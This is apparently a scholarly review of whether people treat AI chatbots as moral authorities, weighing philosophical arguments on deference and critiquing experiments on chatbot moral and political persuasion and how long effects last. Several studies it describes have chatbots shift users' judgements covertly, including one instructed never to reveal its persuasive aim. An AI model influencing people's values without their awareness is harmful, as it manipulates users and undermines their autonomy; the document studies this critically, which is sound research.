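To stay vigilant about a source, people need feedback on its advice, and that feedback is far less clear for moral advice than for driving directions. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, also argues that the process of making chatbots useful may give them characteristics that bypass people's vigilance. Fluency is a plausible example. A person who can explain a difficult question clearly and patiently has usually thought about it, so listeners have some reason to trust the explanation. A chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so its fluency is poor evidence that it is right.

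Those who see AI as an ordinary influence can reply that a friend's moral advice is also hard to test, and that people learn what they can from the reactions of those around them. But this comparison also supports the opposing view, because priests and village elders were hard to test too, and many of them held moral authority for centuries. If AI is like earlier influences, it could resemble priests and elders as easily as it resembles a newspaper.

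Daily use raises a separate problem, because a chatbot can reply to people and help them with other things every day, which a newspaper can't. Wardle (2026) observes that research on using AI to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude. The experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Myers and Everett didn't follow people over months of use either, so they can't show what happens after hundreds of conversations. Deflationists may expect frequent users to become harder to impress, since they see more mistakes. But for that to happen to Daniel, he would have had to notice that his chatbot contradicted itself about the waiter, and remember it the next time he asked.

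### What the view predicts

Suppose a chatbot persuades people that it is acceptable to break a promise for $100, and a stranger then gives them a good argument against doing so. If AI is an ordinary influence, they should move back towards their original view as far as they would if they had read the first argument in a magazine, whether they have used the chatbot for a week or for two years. If AI has become an authority, long-term users should resist the stranger's argument more than new users do, or ask the chatbot what to think of it. If their deference is justified, they should resist only on the kinds of question where the chatbot has proved reliable.

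The deflationary view also implies that a verdict without reasons should do little more than prompt people to think again. Researchers could test this by repeating the laptop experiment with an extra group that rereads the dilemma and receives no recommendation. If that group moves as far towards selling as the people who receive a bare verdict, the people who seemed to defer were only reconsidering. If it doesn't move, the verdict itself had an effect, and deflationists would have to explain why people gave it any weight.

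## The case that deference to AI can be justified

Whether people would be right to treat AI systems as authorities is a separate question from whether they will. Daniel follows his chatbot's advice on how to treat his staff, although its contradictory verdicts on the waiter give him good reason not to. A doctor might ignore a system that is far better than she is at deciding which patients need a bed most urgently, and her patients would suffer. Those who think some deference to AI could be justified claim only that a person sometimes has good reason to let a system's verdict replace her own, even on a moral question. They needn't expect such deference to become common.

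Writers often confuse the question of whether AI deserves authority with the question of whether people will grant it. Proof that a system is reliable would be evidence that it deserves authority, but people might not respond to that proof. Landes and colleagues, for instance, found that a chatbot's useless advice didn't noticeably reduce its later influence. How much people defer to AI may therefore have little to do with how much deference is justified.

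### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from the observation that people often fall short of standards they sincerely hold. A shopper who cares about animals may choose eggs by the picture on the box, and racial bias can distort the judgements of people committed to equality. Governments are inconsistent too. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not.

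Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would ask a user what she values, gather the relevant facts and tell her which option fits those values best. If she couldn't state her principles, it would ask what she thought appropriate in various situations and work out rules from her answers. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions and is always consistent. Firth used this judge's reactions to explain what moral statements mean. The software would have a more modest role, telling the user only what she ought to do given her own principles.

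The condition limits which questions the user defers to the software on. She relies on it to tell her which farm keeps its hens outdoors, but not whether hens matter. An ordinary chatbot has no such limit. If Daniel asks whether to fine the waiter without saying what he cares about, the chatbot has to supply a view of fairness, and that view can change without his knowledge. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Someone who followed the advice before and after the update would have acted on different principles without hearing any argument for the change.

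However, the distinction between applying principles and supplying them is hard to maintain. The principle that the neediest should come first doesn't settle whether a diabetic man sleeping in his car needs a room more than a pregnant woman on a friend's sofa, so the software would have to decide how much each fact counts. Giubilini and Savulescu also want moral experts to build in filters, such as one against recommending killing or stealing, and they imagine ready-made Catholic and utilitarian versions. They welcome advice that a user finds too demanding, such as giving half her income to charity, because it might make her rethink her principles. Ideally, they write, the software might even become a persuader, which would go far beyond applying the user's principles.

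Queloz objects that powerful parties could use personalised AI advisers to manipulate their users. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out outside interference if developers follow it. But a supermarket that ran an ethical shopping adviser would have an obvious reason not to follow it.

### A tired official

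Helen, a hypothetical housing officer, decides 100 applications for emergency rooms each month. She believes that rooms should go to the people in most need and that an applicant's accent shouldn't matter. She knows that she gets impatient in the afternoons and is kinder to people who remind her of her family. If she could review every file when rested, she would stand by 80 of her decisions and reverse 20. Her office tests a system that applies her stated criteria, and it matches her rested judgement in 92 cases.

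Helen seems to have good reason to follow the system under Raz's test, because she would decide better with it than alone. The case also meets his dependence thesis, because need should settle an application whether or not her office has any software. It meets his independence condition because getting the rooms to the right people matters more than having Helen choose who gets them.

Helen would do better still by following the system on most files but not all. Suppose ten of 100 applications depend on something the file leaves out, such as a woman's fear of the man who has come with her. The system gets four of these right, and 88 of the other 90. Helen gets nine of the ten right, but only 71 of the 90. If she can recognise the ten, decides them herself and follows the system on the rest, she will get 97 right.

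Lange argues that AI strengthens the usual objections to preemption, because AI systems are opaque, their authority reinforces itself and they give few signs when they are wrong. Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which a user weighs the system's output together with her other evidence. This would help Helen stay practised enough to notice the frightened woman, but she would also have to weigh the system's verdict against impressions that her bias has already shaped. Lange accepts that the view is demanding in practice.

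The worked case also assumes that Helen's standards are good. The figure of 92 measures agreement with her rested judgement, whereas Raz's test concerns the reasons that actually apply to her. If she believed that foreigners should wait longer, a system that followed her standards faithfully would help her wrong them more consistently. A filter could block that principle, but Helen would then be deferring to whoever chose the filter, and would need some reason to trust them.

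### Ratings of moral expertise

People who ask a chatbot for principles as well as facts need grounds for thinking that it judges well. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people rate a chatbot's moral answers. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Participants compared the passages on ten qualities, and only seven guessed that a machine had written any of them.

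Participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students, though no more compassionate. The preference was consistent but limited. On average, a participant agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80 per cent of them correctly identified that passage more than half the time.

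The questions were mostly easy. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to rob a stranger at gunpoint, so participants were comparing explanations more than verdicts. The human writers were undergraduates, although the researchers had selected the best answers from a group of 68.

In the first experiment of a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, 501 people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. In the second, which made a harder comparison, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Participants found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about as nuanced, according to "OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds" in *The Decoder*.

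These ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right, because the raters could judge it only by their own moral views. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, advice to take the unselfish option scored 79 out of 100 for quality and advice to take the selfish option scored 39, although GPT-4o wrote both from similar instructions. Participants may have been right to prefer the unselfish advice, but people in a town that approved of forced marriage would probably also give high ratings to an adviser who recommended it.

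*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' high ratings to their writing style. Style may also explain why Meincke and colleagues found no such advantage in usefulness when they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. But they also used a different model and different raters from Dillion and colleagues, so style may not explain the whole gap.

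The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in *Scientific American*'s "AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist" that a quick reader might reject an answer that the columnist, Appiah, had thought about at length. Maier, whose team found biases and inconsistencies in several models' moral advice, warns in *PsyPost*'s "New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice" that compelling answers may not be sound. High ratings are better evidence that a chatbot could gain de facto authority than that it would deserve it. Even the evidence that it could gain authority is mixed, since the people who preferred GPT-4's answers in the study by Aharoni and colleagues were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice.

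### What a person loses by deferring

Many philosophers would object to moral deference even if the adviser were reliable. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking the matter through. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thinks moral understanding consists of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. Eleanor couldn't explain her new view to her children or work out whether it applies to leather shoes.

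*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* replies that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account neglects first-hand experience. This doesn't obviously help the case for AI advisers, because a person who has never cared for a dying parent may lack understanding that no explanation can supply, whether from a friend or a chatbot.

Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, as *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* recounts. Someone who visits a sick friend only because a chatbot told her to does the right thing without responding to her friend's need.

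*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives a person at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on it. Eleanor, whose friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, could stop eating it tonight and think about the reasons tomorrow. If she disregarded her friend, she would have neither the knowledge nor the understanding. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, emphasises that a person who insists on using her own judgement when she knows someone else's is more reliable increases the risk that she will wrong others.

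Enoch's argument is strongest for people like Helen. If a man sleeps outside because she was tired when she made her decision, he gains nothing from her having decided for herself. Hills's objection is stronger in private life, where people often care about the motive as much as the act. Daniel's brother would have reason to feel cheated if he learned that a chatbot had decided he should be forgiven.

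To get round the problem, Landes and colleagues favour having users assess the reasons in a chatbot's answer for themselves. A good reason is still good when it comes from an unreliable source. But a user who succeeds is no longer deferring, so the proposal doesn't show that deference is justified.

### How to check a moral expert

McGrath raises a puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true. If they are right, it is strange that people readily defer to experts in other fields but are suspicious of deferring to experts on morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the suspicion is really about deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. On this explanation, deferring to an AI that had been shown to be a better judge could be justified,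 because the AI would not be a peer, but there is no agreed way to show this.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that developers can test a cancer detection system for safety, but it is unclear how they could test a chatbot that serves as adviser, therapist and partner. MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics, shows the difficulty. An ethicist considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, scored each possible response against four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and marked the response she thought right. The software then found a rule that fitted all her answers. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only predict what one of them would say. Ethicists disagree about general principles as well as cases, which is also a problem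 for the expert filters that Giubilini and Savulescu propose.

Some parts of a moral adviser's work are easier to check than others. Helen's office can see whether the system correctly forecasts who will find a room elsewhere, and whether its verdict changes when only the applicant's name is changed. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that chatbots don't always pass even simple tests of consistency. But a system could pass every such test and still have the wrong priorities.

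In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose using AI to correct ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement. Their test case is the allocation of donated kidneys. A hospital could use its records to check how well a system predicts which patients will survive longest with a new kidney, but not to settle whether a young patient should come before one who has waited for years. The case for deference is therefore strongest where people already agree on the standard and the system only applies it.

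### Good answers and the right to decide

Even if the system ranked every housing applicant correctly, it might lack political authority. Helen can choose to let it correct her, but the man it turns down had no choice about being ranked by it. He can reasonably ask who decided that illness should count for more than age, and why.

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government by algorithm. He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that relying on algorithms can make both harder even when the results are good. Seth Lazar, who writes about algorithmic power, similarly holds that good ends aren't enough to justify power, because it also matters how people exercise it and whether they have the right to. The man without a room is owed public reasons for the decision, and someone must answer for it.

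Defenders of AI can reply that human officials are opaque too. An official may not know why she disliked an applicant, whereas software with explicit criteria could list each criterion and its weight. This reply is less convincing for a chatbot, which can write a clear justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its verdict. An explanation also doesn't make anyone accountable, because an applicant might understand exactly why he was refused and still have nobody with the power to change the decision.

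An elected council could meet much of the objection by voting on the criteria, publishing them and setting up a tribunal to hear appeals. The system's verdicts would then bind applicants because the council had adopted its criteria, much as a tax table binds taxpayers because a parliament approved it. An official title alone, such as the one Albania gave its AI minister, would not be enough. Commercial chatbots have no such mandate. The council's arrangement would fail if councillors couldn't tell how the criteria worked in practice, or if nobody on the tribunal could assess a claim without asking the system.

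## Do changes in moral judgement last?

Most experiments on AI moral advice end within minutes. They can show that advice changed a judgement, but the three views disagree mainly about what happens later. A few researchers have followed up with people about two weeks after a conversation to see whether its effect had lasted. How to interpret a lasting effect depends on why people changed their minds, and the shorter experiments provide better evidence about that.

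### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them by sending it down a side track, where one person will die instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

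In both versions, people who read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to call it right than people who read advice against it. In the bridge version, the majority took whichever side the advice favoured. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it must have caused the gap. The size of the gap is less certain because they analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could afterwards say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember advice may also be the people it affects most. Every participant received one kind of advice or the other, so the experiment can't show how far either kind moved people from what they would have thought without advice.

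Participants seemed not to notice the influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 67 per cent thought the same was true of the other participants. But the judgements they thought they would have made without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read.

This makes it harder to describe the result as authority. These participants believed they had made up their own minds, so they weren't obeying ChatGPT in Weber's sense. They may have deferred without realising it, but they can hardly have regarded ChatGPT as entitled to settle the question. The journal version's more cautious title, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, fits the findings better. The result also gives a reason to expect some changes to last, since someone who thinks their new judgement was theirs all along has no reason to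 reconsider it once they have forgotten the conversation.

The contradictory advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a later version gave more utilitarian advice. That version's effects on different users would therefore be less likely to cancel out.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

In the first experiment, all of ChatGPT's answers came with an argument, so the argument may have persuaded participants. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested this in a follow-up with 1,269 people, some of whom received answers without an argument. Participants accepted the answers as readily without an argument as with one.

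This is better evidence of deference than the first experiment, because people who received only a verdict had no argument from ChatGPT to persuade them. But the same thing happened when people believed that the adviser was human, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. *Justification optional*, a later version of the paper, suggests that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who can't decide whether to push the stranger may use a recommendation as she would use a coin toss, following whichever answer she gets without treating the adviser as an authority.

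Two other findings support this explanation. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reported two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though it didn't change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making a wrong decision were more easily influenced by both advisers, but their trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them. Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across the four studies in his dissertation, and he concluded that people use AI's advice to save effort. However, some of his participants abandoned a choice they had already made when the advice opposed it, which a coin toss wouldn't usually make people do.

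In another experiment, a supposed AI influenced people's moral judgements much more when it gave reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which a person hears the rest of a group agree on a wrong answer before giving her own. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. In two others, participants heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. It gave only an answer in one group and added a sentence or two of justification in the other. A control group judged the dilemmas alone. In 12 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally think right. The AI that gave reasons drew people towards these answers about as strongly as the human majority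 did, and much more strongly than the AI that gave none (d = 0.80).

Reasons may have mattered here because the scripted answers were unpopular. Both sides of the trolley problem have familiar defenders, so an unexplained verdict for either seems respectable. An unexplained verdict for something that looks plainly wrong seems more like a malfunction, and some participants who heard one said the AI needed more training. Adding a sentence about an ethical principle may have been enough to make the answer seem defensible. That would fit Landes and colleagues' finding that advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons made it less persuasive.

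Venerina and colleagues also asked participants to write down their answers privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People had gone along with the other humans in public while keeping their own view, but they apparently meant what they said after hearing the AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that AI's reasons may produce a deeper change that outlasts the conversation. The written answers can't show that the change lasts, because participants gave them in the same session. Participants also had little reason to pretend to agree with a machine, which may be why their spoken and written answers matched. The direction of the change is also in doubt, because the researchers describe the scripted answers as based on moral rules but conclude that the AI made people more utilitarian.

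The interviews suggest that people can look up to an AI without feeling that they have given up a decision. One participant agreed that the AI that gave reasons knew more about morality than they did, but described the decisions as entirely their own.

### Two weeks after a five-minute conversation

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and analysed the 53 who provided complete data. Participants read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each one, they rated the act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something else, such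 as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Of the participants, 47 rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

The persuasive chatbot argued against the rating the participant had just given, encouraging leniency if it was above 5 and strictness if it was below 5. It was instructed to use questions and comparisons, for example about the pressure on the wrongdoer or the harm to other people, and never to reveal its aim or tell her to change her rating. It therefore gave participants things to consider but no verdict to defer to. The table shows the average ratings of those who completed the follow-up.

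| What the chatbot did | Before | After five minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved slightly further, but their tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings in either direction. The ratings of the acts that participants hadn't discussed also fell by 0.2 points over the whole period. Subtracting this general drift leaves an effect on leniency of 0.47 points both after five minutes and after two weeks.

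The claim that the change grew rests on Cohen's d, which for strictness rose from 1.58 to 2.27 in the main text, or 2.07 in the abstract. But participants' ratings also became more spread out, which d should take into account. Dividing each average rise by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings before and after it gives a d of about 0.95 both times, so at most the change lasted without fading.

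### Ratings that would have moved anyway

Even that weaker claim faces the problem of regression to the mean. Any rating depends partly on chance factors, such as the participant's mood or how carefully she read the question. So an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low rating by a higher one, even if nothing has happened in between.

Suppose a student would usually give a 6 to a teacher who hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, but she is irritable on the day of the experiment and gives an 8. The chatbot encourages leniency. Two weeks later she is in her usual mood and gives a 6. She would have given that rating even if she had ignored the chatbot, but she seems to have changed her mind. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, chance and persuasion would move the ratings in the same direction.

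Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement. They divide the undiscussed acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, to compare each persuaded group with acts that started on the same side. Over the first five minutes, only the ratings of the discussed acts changed. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. It is less useful for judging what happened afterwards, because people can easily remember and repeat a rating they gave five minutes earlier.

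By the follow-up, the high ratings of the undiscussed acts had fallen significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. If the average for the undiscussed acts had started at 7.5, stayed there for five minutes and then fallen to 7.0, the chatbot would account for only 0.2 points of the roughly 0.7-point fall in the ratings it had tried to lower.

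Comparing the first and third ratings of discussed and undiscussed acts that started at similar levels could settle whether the changes lasted. Teng and colleagues compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. They also don't report the average ratings of the matched undiscussed acts, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

The study's overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. For the discussed acts, it counts every move in the chatbot's direction as positive, so falls from high ratings and rises from low ones add up. For the undiscussed acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so changes caused by regression to the mean tend to cancel out. The difference between the two at follow-up (d = 0.41) therefore probably exaggerates the chatbot's effect. A better design would randomly assign the direction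 of the chatbot's argument, regardless of the participant's initial rating.

The chatbot also had little lasting effect on a closely related judgement, how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Participants' ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations. Two weeks later the overall difference had disappeared, though punishment ratings did rise where the chatbot had encouraged strictness. If the conversations had changed people's values, as the paper's title claims, they should probably have changed views about punishment more consistently.

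Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to change their minds and still like him, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, since an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and a five-minute discussion might have a lasting effect whether a chatbot or a person leads it.

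### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by assigning people to chatbots at random, regardless of what they already thought. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from consequences. The 124 people in the final sample first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

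Someone who would push a sailor overboard to save 20 passengers may care a great deal about saving lives, or may have little objection to drowning a sailor. Counting people's answers wouldn't show which of these had changed, so Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to separate them. It needs two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does less good, like pushing the sailor overboard to save some crates of fish, and the act is wrong by either standard.

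The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer about a harmful act with some probability, U. When it doesn't, an aversion to harm leads her to reject the act with probability D, and otherwise she accepts it. In cases where both concerns favour rejecting the act, she rejects it with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Where they conflict, concern for consequences makes her accept it, so she rejects it with probability (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second rate by 1 − U gives D.

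Two people might each reject the harm in four of the ten conflicting dilemmas. The first also rejects it in nine of the other ten, so her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and her D is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. She cares about consequences and dislikes causing harm. The second rejects it in only five of the other ten, so his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.44. He is willing to cause harm even when it does little good. The conflicting dilemmas alone would make the two look identical. The method can't calculate D for someone whose U is exactly 1, because that would mean dividing by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant.

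Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their inclination towards rules and d = 0.98 in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 59 and 74 per cent of their initial size.

Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay". That is reasonable for the inclination towards consequences, where the decline within the group wasn't statistically significant, although a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a group of 64 people. It is less reasonable for the inclination towards rules, where the gap between the groups shrank by two-fifths in a fortnight, partly because the group that had talked to the consequence-based chatbot drifted towards rules. The people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot kept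 about 72 per cent of their own increase. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of political conversations remained after a month, but it used a longer interval and a different measure, so the figures can't show whether moral changes last longer than political ones.

The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without talking to an AI. The two groups can still be compared with each other, because both had the same practice with the same questions. But it is hard to say how much either chatbot changed people's judgements, since judging 20 dilemmas three times may itself change how people answer them.

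A more serious limitation is that participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time. Lyu and colleagues think the effect lasted because people had internalised the chatbot's arguments, and they consider two weeks long enough to reduce the role of memory. But a participant could remember deciding against pushing the sailor and repeat that answer without having adopted any general principle. If she had changed how she thinks about harm, her answers to new dilemmas should have changed too, but the follow-up didn't include any.

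### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues is the best evidence that moral influence spreads to questions a chatbot never discussed. It involved 274 people in the United States and included a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot favoured rules more (d = 0.77) and consequences less (d = −0.75), while those who talked to the consequence-based chatbot favoured consequences more (d = 0.67).

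Everyone then gave their views on 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. To estimate the effect on these views, Lyu and colleagues calculated how much the rule-based chatbot had strengthened people's inclination towards rules, and how closely that inclination was associated with opposition to each policy. They estimated that, by strengthening this inclination, the chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for abortion. The consequence-based chatbot had no significant effect on support for any policy through people's inclination towards consequences.

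Lyu and colleagues had predicted this difference. Someone who thinks in terms of rules may believe that approving a new policy could make her responsible for a wrong, and that leaving things as they are is safer. Someone who thinks about consequences could support or oppose the same policy, depending on what she expects it to do.

The evidence that the chatbot's influence spread to policy views is limited. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's inclinations, so the link between inclinations and policy views is only a correlation. Religious belief, for example, might make people both more attached to rules and more opposed to abortion. The analysis also covers only one way the chatbot could have affected policy views. The rule-based chatbot weakened people's concern for consequences as well, which could have pushed some of their views the other way. A more direct test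 is whether people who had talked to the chatbot supported the policies less than the control group did, but the main text reports only the indirect effects.

The moral shift also turns people against an odd combination of policies: abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. It looks more like a general reluctance to approve anything new than a set of political convictions. Lyu and colleagues' explanation allows for this, but they couldn't test it because every policy in the experiment was new. They could describe the same policies to another group as existing laws and ask whether to repeal them. If the rule-based chatbot then made people more supportive of keeping abortion legal, it would have made them more cautious about change without giving them a view about abortion.

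Participants gave their views on the policies straight after judging the dilemmas, so this experiment tests whether an effect spreads from the dilemmas to the policies, but not whether it lasts. The first experiment tested whether effects last, but did not measure spread.

### Deference and persistence in separate experiments

The evidence that people defer and the evidence that changes last also come from different experiments. The follow-up by Krügel and colleagues came closest to detecting preemption, because some participants received verdicts without reasons, but it measured judgements only once. The experiments by Teng and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues measured judgements again after two weeks, but their chatbots discussed the issues with people, and neither experiment had a group that received a verdict without reasons.

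A judgement that someone adopts on a chatbot's word alone may therefore be much less durable than these results suggest. Amina still holds her view on assisted dying after a year because she has an argument she can repeat to herself. A participant who accepted a recommendation in order to escape an unpleasant dilemma has no such argument to remember, and might answer differently the next day. If so, the changes that last longest would tend to involve the least deference, and the fact that a change lasted would not be evidence of authority.

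The experiments also can't show whether people would choose to consult the chatbot again. Participants used it because the researchers told them to, and they had no chance to return to it when they faced a new question. At follow-up they judged alone. This could reveal dependence only in people who already relied on the chatbot, and a single session is unlikely to make people rely on it.

Teng and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI and how uneasy they felt making decisions without it, but they report only the average answers. If the people who already relied on AI most had also changed their judgements most, or kept the change longest, that would have been some support for the view that repeated use builds authority.

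## Do changes in political attitudes last?

Experiments on political persuasion give better estimates of persistence than those on moral judgement, because they are much larger and several of them follow people for a month or more. In nearly all of them, though, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds, which isn't what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to explain a tax proposal.

### A month after one conversation

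*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British politics on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position that the researchers had chosen on one of 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

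In the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o shifted people's attitudes by about 9 points. The researchers contacted participants again a month later. The manuscript of the article, which *Science* published, reports that 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained after conversations about ten selected issues, and 42 per cent after conversations about a much wider range. At those rates, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

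These rates cover only the people who answered both surveys. If those who found the conversation forgettable were less likely to answer the second survey, the true rates are lower. But Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem of regression to the mean in Teng and colleagues' study by comparing people who had talked to a persuasive model with people who hadn't.

Conversation also persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

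### Election conversations in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change how people felt about well-known candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland produced shifts two to three times as large, perhaps because American participants had already heard so much about Trump.

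The follow-up took place only in the United States, where 84 per cent of participants returned, about 41 days after the conversation. Lin and colleagues report that roughly a third of the immediate effect remained. They calculated this by using the change in each person's answer straight after the conversation to predict the change that remained at the follow-up, rather than by comparing people who had heard the case for Harris with people who had heard the case for Trump. The result would be 1 if people had kept all of their immediate change and 0 if they had kept none. It was 0.34, or 0.25 if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view.

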